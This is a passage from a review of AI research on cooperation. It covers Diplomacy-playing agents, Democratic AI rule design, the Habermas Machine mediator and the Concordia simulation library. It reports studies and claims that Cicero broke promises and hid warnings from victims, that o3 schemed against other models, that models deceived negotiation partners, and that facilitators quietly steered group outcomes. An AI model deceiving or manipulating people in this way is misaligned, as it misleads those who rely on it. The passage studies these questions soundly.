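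Punishing also hurts the agent that does it, as the drop from 20% to 18% shows. If many players break agreements, these losses add up, and an agent that kept learning might stop punishing or start cheating. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that playing several games with the same opponents or tracking reputations might make cooperation last.

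### What commitment depended on

Each contract listed the permitted orders, and everyone saw the actual orders at the end of the turn, so the agents could identify breaches exactly and never punished an innocent partner. They also knew the rules of the game, which have no element of chance, and could simulate the effects of a deal. Kramár and colleagues list this as a limitation. In a business deal, one side may fail to deliver through bad luck, and the other may be unable to tell this from a deliberate breach.

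The protocols also helped the agents, who didn't have to work out what an offer meant or what to negotiate about, and couldn't make vague promises. In the first Diplomacy experiments and in Gifting, the software also enforced the contracts, so those results show how useful commitment is, but not how agents could achieve it without outside help. Even the decision to punish came from the researchers, whereas the agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' work learned from each other what to punish.

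Sanctions also depended on the same players meeting turn after turn. They would have had no effect on an agent that made one deal and left, or that could come back under a new name.

### Cicero and the dispute over honesty

Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, negotiated with people in English instead of using a fixed protocol. A planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, with a penalty for predictions that strayed too far from human play. It then chose the orders Cicero planned to give and the orders Cicero would try to get from the player it was talking to. A language model trained on 40,408 human games with messages turned this plan into a message, and filters removed nonsense and messages that would harm Cicero's position.

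Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know they were facing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. DeepMind's negotiating agents had only played other agents.

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. The planner gave the language model the orders Cicero intended to play, but it revised those orders after every message, and Cicero played the latest version. Cicero could therefore make a promise that matched its plan at the time and break it by the end of the turn. One filter also held back messages that would have warned a victim of an attack.

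Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, cited Cicero as an example of a system that had learned to deceive. They define deception as systematically causing others to hold false beliefs while pursuing some goal other than the truth. This definition covers the effect of a system's messages over time, whereas Meta's defence is mainly about whether each message matched the plan behind it. A player who relies on an outdated promise holds a false belief even if the promise matched Cicero's plan when it was made, so the disagreement is about whether Cicero caused such beliefs systematically.

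In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which people knew that Cicero was among the players. Everyone entered their intended orders before negotiating, and software compared these plans with the messages and the final orders.

| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
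| Messages that the human recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | not applicable | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did, though people suspected it of lying more often than they suspected each other. Their suspicions are weak evidence, since they recognised only five of the 45 lies they admitted telling each other. The software used to detect broken commitments was also unreliable. About half of its reports were false alarms, and it couldn't detect the betrayal of a general promise to be allies. The results suggest that Cicero didn't deceive people unusually often, but they don't show that it was honest.

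Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, mostly through tactics. In another 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Kramár and colleagues had found a much larger benefit from negotiation, but their agents could make exact, binding deals, and both sides estimated the value of a deal with the same networks.

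### Language models at the board

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets any such model play and negotiate. Larger models did best, but smaller ones played adequately. Results vary a lot from game to game, which had made Diplomacy hard to study. The paper also presented a method for quickly repeating and analysing key moments in a game.

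In an article for Every, Duffy wrote that OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. These impressions come from particular games and don't show how often each model would behave this way under other instructions. Standard Diplomacy doesn't reward peace itself. *Welfare Diplomacy*, a variant for testing cooperation in language models, makes players divide their effort between conquest and the welfare of their own country, so a peaceful strategy can earn a high score.

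Specialized training still helps with tactics. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model for the version of Diplomacy without messages and tested it against six copies of one opponent at a time. The opponents included Cicero with its search turned off. The model won 22.3% of its games, compared with the 14% expected if all seven players were equally strong.

Success in negotiation is a poor guide to whether a model keeps its word. *PieArena* (2026), a test of business negotiation, found that leading language models could negotiate as well as MBA students. The models also differed in how much they deceived the other side, which a score based only on the final deal would not have shown.

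## Designing rules for human groups with reinforcement learning

DeepMind's Diplomacy agents negotiated under rules that researchers had written, but in other projects researchers trained agents to design the rules for human players. A neural network tried many ways of sharing money among simulated players, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards those that worked best. In the best-known project, Democratic AI, researchers wanted a rule that the human players would vote for.

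### The investment game

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a four-player game. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive an equal amount, between 2 and 10 coins each. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and the rule being tested, called the "referee", divides it among the players.

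The researchers took three rules from political philosophy for comparison:

- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets an equal share.
- **Libertarian:** each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players give, so giving 2 coins out of 4 counts as much as giving 5 out of 10.

Suppose one player has 10 coins and the other three have 4 each. If they give 5, 4, 2 and 0 coins, the fund holds 11 coins and grows to 17.6. The rules then pay out as follows.

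| Player | Coins | Gives | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| A | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under equal shares, C keeps four coins and ends the round with 8.4, while A gives everything and ends with only 4.4. Each coin in the fund returns 0.4 to the player who gave it, and in the experiments contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule removes the temptation to free-ride but leaves the rich player far ahead with 13 coins. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player gives 5 coins and gets 4.4 back. Poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but rich players did not raise their contributions, which left less to share.

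### A rule trained to win votes

Testing thousands of candidate rules on people would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players first:

1. They collected games from about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to imitate them. Each network predicted a player's next contribution from what everyone had received and given so far.
2. They gave the simulated players a way of voting. Pilot games had shown that people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to their starting coins.
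3. They used reinforcement learning to adjust a new rule until it won as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest rival in a simulated tournament.
4. They tested the result on new people and used the new data to repeat the process.

A simulated player votes for rule A over rule B with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 (R_A − R_B)))

where R is the player's payout divided by their starting coins, added up over ten rounds. If R is 12 under A and 11 under B, the player votes for A about 80% of the time.

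In the tests with people, each group played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted. The group then played four more rounds under one of the rules, drawn at random with each rule's chance equal to its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
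| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule mostly paid people according to the share of their coins they gave, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. If B had given one coin instead of two in the example above, the liberal egalitarian rule would still have paid B about 2.3 coins, while the learned rule would have paid B almost nothing.

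The learned rule's advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how unequal the players were. The 2022 preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* reports that the learned rule won 65% of votes when everyone had 10 coins, but only 44% when the poorer players had 2 each.

Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated players that tried to earn as much as possible. When starting coins were unequal, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Of 736 participants, 57% preferred the rule trained on human data. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two rules were about equally popular, so data on human behaviour mattered mainly when players started with unequal amounts.

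The learned rule also beat human referees, winning 62% of the votes. The referees were 61 former players whom the researchers trained for about an hour and paid £2 for every vote they won. They lost partly because they gave too little to poorer players who had contributed most of their coins.

### Managing a shared resource

The fund in the investment game starts from zero every round. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) instead studied a resource that can run out, like the apples in Harvest. A pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, a rule allocates units to four players, who return some to the pool and keep the rest as earnings. Returned units grow by 40%. If the rule allocates all 200 units, the players have to return about 143 to refill the pool, so they can keep only 29% between them. The players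 couldn't talk or make their own rules, unlike the communities that Ostrom studied.

This time, the researchers trained the agent to maximise the players' total earnings instead of their votes. They compared it with three simple rules, using 40 groups of people for each.

| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | All four players still active in those games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 5% | always |
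| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | always |
| Proportional to what each player last returned | 60% | never |
| Learned rule | 65% | 55% of the time |

Under the proportional rule, players who return nothing receive nothing in the next round, so they never have anything to return. In many games, only one player was left, receiving the whole pool. The learned rule also cut off free-riders, but usually only for one to five rounds, and then gave them a generous amount. It shared more equally when the pool was full. Players earned about 150% more in total under the learned rule than under the proportional rule, and inequality was lower.

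Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple formula to copy this behaviour. It divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, with

w = (R / 200)²²

where R is the current size of the pool. A full pool is shared equally. At 190 units, the equal part falls to 32%, and at 150 it is close to zero. In tests with new players, the formula produced about the same total earnings as the learned rule and less inequality. A retrained agent later earned players more than the formula did, but again less equally.

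Players preferred the formula to the retrained agent. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. However, the instructions explained how the formula worked, while players under the agent were told only that it aimed to make them as much money as possible. This difference in explanation may account for some of the preference.

The designer also had more power in the experiment than managers of real fisheries usually have, because players could take only what the rule allocated to them. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which each person is also a local pool and resources move only between neighbours.

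### Recommending who should connect

An agent can also influence a group by changing who interacts with whom. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), groups of 16 people played 15 rounds of a game on a network. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10, while defecting cost nothing. After each round, the agent recommended links to add or remove, and the players could refuse.

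Across all groups, about 70% of players cooperated at the start. The share at the end depended on how the network changed.

| Recommendations | Cooperation in the last round |
| --- | --- |
| None (fixed network) | 42.8% |
| Random | 57.0% |
| Grouping cooperators together | 61.2% |
| Learned by the agent | 77.7% |

The grouping strategy came from Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*. It separates cooperators from defectors, partly to make defection less rewarding. In their experiments, bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. The strategy's weaker result here may therefore be partly due to the different set-up.

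The trained agent linked cooperators to each other and broke up pairs of defectors. Rather than isolating defectors, it moved them into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, especially early in the game. It protected cooperators more as the game went on. Defectors still earned at least as much as cooperators on average, so immediate payoffs can't explain why people kept cooperating. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity probably played a part.

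They also turned the agent's strategy into a simple rule based on the round number and each player's last choice. The rule recommends removing a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. It worked as well as the neural network in 14 new groups. In both this study and the one on shared resources, researchers used a trained agent to discover a strategy that people could then write down.

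### Choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance

In the investment game, people voted knowing whether they were rich or poor. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in five studies with 2,508 participants.

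Each participant harvested trees in a group, with help from an AI assistant. The players' fields were of unequal quality. Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant: help the worst-off players, or maximize the total harvest by helping the players with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

In four of the studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst-off than people who knew their field. In the two largest, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. If people who knew their field were evenly split, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72% of people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off.

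The researchers then assigned everyone a new field and asked whether they would make the same choice again. In the second study, 66% of people who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that choice when it would cost them money, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. The veil didn't have this effect on people who had chosen the largest harvest.

Many participants explained their choice in terms of fairness, and these explanations predicted choices much better than attitudes to risk did. But people gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason. The wording of the principles also seems to matter. When the researchers called them "Principle A" and "Principle B" in the fifth study and showed their effects only in charts, the veil no longer had a reliable effect on which principle people chose.

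The other players in the groups were bots, although most participants believed they were people. In the fourth study, the researchers told participants this, and the veil still made them more likely to choose help for the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues say that such experiments can inform the choice of principles for AI but can't settle it.

### Whether winning a vote makes a rule right

Koster and colleagues presented Democratic AI as a way to align AI with human values without researchers choosing those values. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022), Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh objected that democracy needs political leadership, organised groups and debate in which people can change their minds, as well as majority voting. In *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a review by members of the DeepMind team and others, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues accept that training on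 votes provides "only a limited version of democracy". They hope that language models will help people deliberate as well as vote, which was the purpose of DeepMind's Habermas Machine.

A majority can also vote for a rule that harms a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but consider it less serious in their game because the poor outnumber the rich there, as in most societies. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the agent's objective, much as laws protect them now. The rich player could also make everyone else poorer by refusing to contribute, which is why the rule that neglected the rich player failed. A poor minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection.

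After voting, participants answered questions about the two referees. The best predictor of a person's vote was which referee they thought would make them personally better off. Their views on fairness also predicted their vote, but less strongly. The simulated players voted only on their own payouts, so the agent's training did not account for what people considered fair to others.

The setting also limits the results. Participants were online workers in Britain and the United States who earned up to £8 for a game of 20 to 30 minutes. The software assigned the starting coins at random, so nobody had worked for a larger share, and people may be more willing to redistribute money that came from luck than money earned through work. Players didn't know which referee was an AI, and Koster and colleagues say some might have preferred a human if they had known.

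When votes are the objective, researchers still decide who votes, how to count the votes and which rival rules to include. The preprint presents the choice of rivals as a way for people to keep control. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method, HCMD-zero, that removes this choice. It starts with a random rule, trains a new one to win more votes, tests that on people and repeats. After about seven cycles, it produced a rule more popular than strong alternatives designed by people. Researchers using it still have to decide whose votes count and whether popularity is the right goal. In the shared-resource study, players preferred the formula even though the retrained agent earned them the most money.

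Koster and colleagues call Democratic AI a research method and reject the idea of "AI government". They would have elected representatives put policies into practice. Tacchetti and colleagues also say that such systems aren't ready for real-world use, especially in sensitive areas such as redistributing wealth. One unsolved problem is that people may change how they play to influence a future rule if they know it will be trained on their behaviour.

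## Language models that help people find agreement

Democratic AI let people vote on rules for dividing money, but not discuss or reword them. From 2022, another DeepMind project trained language models to write statements that people with different political views could all endorse. Jan Balaguer, from the Democratic AI team, co-wrote that project's first paper, and Raphael Koster, from the same team, co-wrote the second.

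### Predicting what each person will accept

Developers usually train a language model on the preferences of a typical user. On a question such as "Should we re-nationalise the railways?", there is no typical user to please. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, therefore built a system that predicts each person's reaction separately. They worked with 3,211 people in Britain, in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question, and the system then took four steps:

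1. A language model with 70 billion parameters read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A reward model read one person's opinion beside one candidate and predicted how strongly that person would agree. It did this for every person and every candidate.
3. A welfare function combined the predictions for each candidate into one score.
4. The group saw the candidate with the highest score.

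Participants rated the statements for quality and for how much they agreed with them. The researchers trained the writing model on the best-quality statements and the reward model on the agreement ratings.

The welfare function sets how much the least satisfied person counts. If uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i in a group of n, it is

W = [ (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0, this is the average score, which Bakker and colleagues call utilitarian. It approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 1. As α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest score in the group, which they call Rawlsian after John Rawls, who proposed the veil of ignorance.

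Suppose A and B want to lower the voting age to 16 and C doesn't. Statement X proposes lowering it for all elections, Y proposes starting with local elections, and Z proposes improving civic education before deciding. The predictions run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | A | B | C | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 7 | 7 | 2 | **5.33** | 4.61 | 2 |
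| Y | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.00 | **4.76** | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | **4** |

Each function picks a different winner. The Rawlsian choice is Z, about which everyone is merely neutral.

Bakker and colleagues found that the choice of function made no detectable difference. People rated statements chosen under each of the three functions, and no function did best by its own standard. The utilitarian statements even did slightly better than the Rawlsian ones for the least satisfied person. One explanation is that the utilitarian version already wrote statements that dissenters could accept, which left the other functions little to improve.

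The full system worked better than simpler ones. Groups preferred its statements to ones from the same language model without the extra training more than 70% of the time. People also preferred its best statement to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time, although the other members had not been trying to write a compromise. When a group started out divided, everyone at least mildly agreed with one of the system's statements 41% of the time.

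To test whether the statements were popular because they were vague enough to suit anybody, the researchers sometimes left out one or two opinions without telling the group. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the result less, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the statements depended on what the group had written.

### How the Habermas Machine works

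The successor to this system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named after the German theorist Jürgen Habermas. On their reading, Habermas proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The machine acts as a caucus mediator, one who hears each side in private and then proposes something that all of them might accept. A round takes about 15 minutes:

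1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The language model drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. The reward model predicts how each participant would rank them.
4. The Schulze voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
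6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner.
7. The machine drafts and selects new statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The main change from 2022 is that rankings replaced scores. A welfare function assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it rewards exaggeration. If C wrote a more heated opinion about the voting age, the predictions for C might become 1 for X, 5 for Y and 7 for Z. Y would then win instead of X, with an average of 5.67 against 5 for both X and Z. C's ranking would still be Z, Y, X. Under the Schulze method, X wins either way because A and B both put it first. However, the method also ignores strong objections that are sincere.

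The Schulze method is also clone-invariant, so similar statements don't split the vote when a language model writes several versions of the same idea, as it often does. When the researchers removed parts of the machine one by one, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, the researchers trained a member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and promised them a bonus for every statement that beat the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. These were longer, at 126 words on average against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the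 opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced one.

Critiques also helped. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. To test whether they did so only because they had put more work into the revised statement, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

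To measure division, the researchers asked everyone before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high", then subtracted the percentage on one side from the percentage on the other. If four out of five people agree, the result is 80 − 20 = 60. This figure rose by about eight points on average, and the share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The figure didn't change in 75 other groups, where people only read and rated one another's opinions.

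Mediation therefore did more to bring views together than exposure to other views did. It is less clear whether the mediator has to be an AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won. Participants themselves reported no change of view in 60% of rounds and a move towards the group in 30%.

A mediator can win approval by siding with the majority. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used a neural network that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line between a clear yes and a clear no. They then calculated how much weight each statement gave to the minority, where 0 would put the statement at the majority's position and 1 at the minority's. The first statements gave minorities an average weight of 0.29, in line with their average 29% share of their groups. In the revised statements the weight rose to 0.36,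 probably because the minority had more to criticise.

This measure covers the text's position, not whether people in the minority felt represented by it. Unlike the text, opinions moved more often toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

For a more realistic test, the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Division fell about as much as before. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to get rose from 39% to 51%, but nobody seemed to change their mind about Brexit.

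Opinions in different groups moved in the same direction on several questions, which could mean the machine's statements were swaying them. The researchers found no link between the slant of the statements and the shifts in opinion, though with 200 people they could have missed a small one. The assembly also lacked the expert testimony that real assemblies include.

### Objections and replies

People can agree on a statement without agreeing on what to do. In an example from the 2022 paper, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits, and one wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. The system wrote that current limits were appropriate and proposed stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of speed. The statement left out what enforcement would cost and who would pay for it, which a council would still have to debate.

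Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), goes further and objects to agreement as the goal. He argues that in Habermas's own theory, a real discussion requires people to be open to agreement but can end without it. The machine doesn't allow for that outcome, because failing to produce an agreed statement would count as a failure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by a critic named Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves.

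Some of the machine's developers and other colleagues discuss several of these issues in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They say that a group statement can record remaining disagreements, and that it is a proposal for people to debate, amend or reject. This describes what a mediator could do, but the existing machine selects statements by predicted approval, which they accept might lead to short, bland texts in much larger groups.

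Participants never speak to each other, so nobody has to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees. Palomo Hernández counts only four points at which they act, twice to write and twice to judge what the machine has written. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from Communications of the ACM, makes the related point that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life.

The developers reply that privacy lets people say what they think without worrying how it looks. In their surveys, most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, and almost none felt pushed towards a view. They concede that trust and empathy are harder to build this way, and that a policy may fail if the people who have to carry it out don't trust each other. Nobody knows yet how much this matters, because the experiments ended with a statement that no one had to act on.

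Whoever runs the mediator also has power over the result. In the experiments, a language model wrote the questions from the researchers' examples, and the researchers then removed any questions they thought might provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that citizens should set their own agenda, though he accepts that the machine could work with questions they choose. He also suspects that the project helps Google by making AI look beneficial and so weakening demands for regulation, but he offers no evidence that this motive affected the design.

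The predicted votes are a subtler source of power. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. Participants rank the final few statements, but the predictions determine which ones they see. If the reward model mispredicts the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, those people may never see statements they would have liked. The developers suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct any errors. They do not yet know who should train and run such a system.

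The machine doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief may get a well-written statement of it. Tessler and colleagues say the machine should be one part of a process that also has balanced membership and expert evidence. In their 2026 paper, they add that a language model could answer factual questions or help people put their views into words beforehand, but they warn that a model that coaches people could also manipulate them.

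That paper also raises the problem that the machine depends on people being sincere. Someone who uses it often might learn what to write to move the statement toward their own view. Rankings make exaggeration less useful, but they don't remove the incentive to misrepresent a view. In the experiments, the statement had no practical consequences, so people had little reason to try.

### Later experiments

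In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people, in groups of three, discuss how to divide donations among charities. Each discussion was a five-minute live chat, in most cases with a language model as facilitator. Groups that agreed more had more influence over how $7,200 in real money was shared out.

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, though participants preferred having one. Participants said they felt more included, but they didn't take part more equally. The facilitators also moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, even where overall agreement stayed the same. Participants trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitators steered the result.

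The experiment differs too much from the Habermas Machine study to count as a failed replication. The facilitators were general-purpose models with written instructions, people talked to each other directly, and there was no simulated election. The payment scheme also gave every group a reason to agree without help. Still, the experiment suggests that approval is weak evidence that a mediator is fair, and the Habermas Machine is trained to gain approval.

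AI may be more useful before a discussion starts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups. Some first talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than discussions with no preparation, and 0.27 higher than discussions after reflecting alone. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed. Because participants still argued with each other, this approach avoids one of the main objections to the Habermas Machine.

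Other researchers have tried to improve the statements or save people's time:

- *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) returns to the Rawlsian idea and searches for the text that suits the least satisfied person best. Its main measure is how likely a language model would be to write that text when given each person's opinion, so it doesn't show that people would be more satisfied.
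- *Habermolt* (2026) starts from the fact that people must keep reading and writing as a discussion develops. It hands the deliberation to AI representatives, which saves effort but takes people even further out of the exchange.
- Tessler and colleagues proposed in 2026 that 1,000 people could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. The original experiments went no higher than five people at a time.

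### Use outside the laboratory

Google DeepMind has published the machine's questions and the ratings used to train it. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues listed only potential uses for the machine, from school boards to treaty negotiations.

Public bodies have also tried related tools. In 2025 Jigsaw, a Google unit, helped run a month-long online consultation on the future of Warren County, Kentucky, which it describes in *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*. About 4,000 people took part, according to *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025). Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reported that Jigsaw's software, Sensemaker, helped make sense of their responses, and that volunteers then began turning the ideas into recommendations for county leaders. Local leaders told Jigsaw that AI had saved an average of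 28 working days. Washington, D.C., used a Stanford platform at a public session about government AI in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025).

Wider use also depends on whether people will take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they already distrusted AI. The study didn't show them any statements written by AI. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments endorsed statements they knew an algorithm had written, but they had already agreed to take part. If people who distrust AI stay away, an assembly could reach agreement more easily but represent the public less well.

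## Concordia and simulated societies of language-model agents

Concordia is a software library for agent-based modelling, in which social scientists simulate many individuals and study what their interactions produce. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues introduced the library in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). They called their approach generative agent-based modelling because a language model generates both the individuals' behaviour and the world around them.

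### From rewards to roles

Several of Concordia's developers, including Leibo and Vezhnevets, had spent years training agents with rewards. The reward-trained agents in Harvest could not propose rules because they had no language. Concordia's agents can talk, so researchers can study whether a community that shares a fishery makes laws to manage it, and under what conditions those laws work.

The developers also wanted to avoid specifying payoffs. In game theory and reinforcement learning, the modeller must decide in advance what every outcome is worth to every player. Hughes and colleagues, for example, had to choose how much weight their agents gave to envy and guilt. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) argues that small changes to such numbers can greatly change a model's results, and that modellers have little evidence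 for choosing them.

Concordia borrows the "logic of appropriateness" from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. In their account, people generally act as if they had asked themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. For example, someone who stands up when a judge enters a courtroom probably hasn't calculated the benefits of standing. March and Olsen contrast this logic with the "logic of consequences", in which people compare the likely results of their options.

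A language model can answer March and Olsen's questions because it was trained on a great deal of human writing about how people behave. It predicts how a text about a particular person would continue, rather than maximising a reward. Agents built on the model can still pursue goals, and may even act like the rational players of economic theory if the prompt describes them as economists.

By 2026, Leibo and colleagues had turned this design into a theory of human behaviour, which also informs their view of alignment. They don't deny that incentives affect people, but they argue that completing familiar patterns explains the same behaviour more simply and also allows for tastes that change through experience and social contact. Whether the theory is simpler is debatable, because although it doesn't use payoffs, it starts with a large network trained on the culture whose norms it is supposed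 to explain. Leibo and colleagues accept that it therefore explains less about where culture came from or how children acquire it.

### One turn in Concordia

Suppose that Alice, a simulated fisher, has 5 coins and wants a net that Bob is selling for 8. A turn goes through these steps:

1. **Memory.** Alice's long-term memory is a collection of sentences about her past. New observations, such as "Bob is selling a net for 8 coins", go straight into it.
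2. **Components.** Each component keeps track of one aspect of Alice or her circumstances, such as her plans or finances. It searches her memory and has the language model summarise what it finds. Some components use ordinary code instead, for example to work out hunger from the calories an agent has eaten.
3. **Attempted action.** The software combines the components' answers into a prompt and asks what Alice does next. The model might write "Alice offers Bob 8 coins for the net".
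4. **Event.** The Game Master, which also runs on a language model, decides what actually happens. It keeps track of quantities such as money and votes, called grounded variables. Alice has only 5 coins, so it rules that she can't pay.
5. **Observations.** The Game Master records the event and updates any grounded variables that have changed. It then tells each agent what that agent would have noticed, and these observations enter the agents' memories.

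In symbols, if z stands for the answers of Alice's components and w for those of the Game Master's, the action a and the event e are random draws from the language model p:

a ~ p(· | f(z)) and e ~ p(· | g(w), a)

where f and g arrange the answers into prompts. Two runs from the same starting point can therefore turn out differently. The network itself stays the same throughout, so Alice changes only as her memories and her descriptions of herself change.

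The name "Game Master" comes from *Dungeons & Dragons* and similar games, in which one player narrates the world and rules on what the others try to do. The first examples released with Concordia included a small-town election with a smear campaign against one candidate. Concordia could also simulate phones. If an agent decided to arrange a meeting, a second Game Master turned that decision into a command for a calendar app, which could be a mock-up or a real service.

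### Version 2 and its users

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a redesigned Concordia modelled on the software used to build video games. Players and Game Masters are now both entities, each made up of a name and a set of components. An entity can also represent a company or a court. In each entity, exactly one component chooses the action, and the others supply context. Researchers can test a different theory of decision-making by replacing only the component that chooses the action.

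Programmers write the components, and other users can combine them into new scenarios without writing code. Users also choose whether agents act all at once (as in a market), in turns (as in a conversation), or at any time (as on social media).

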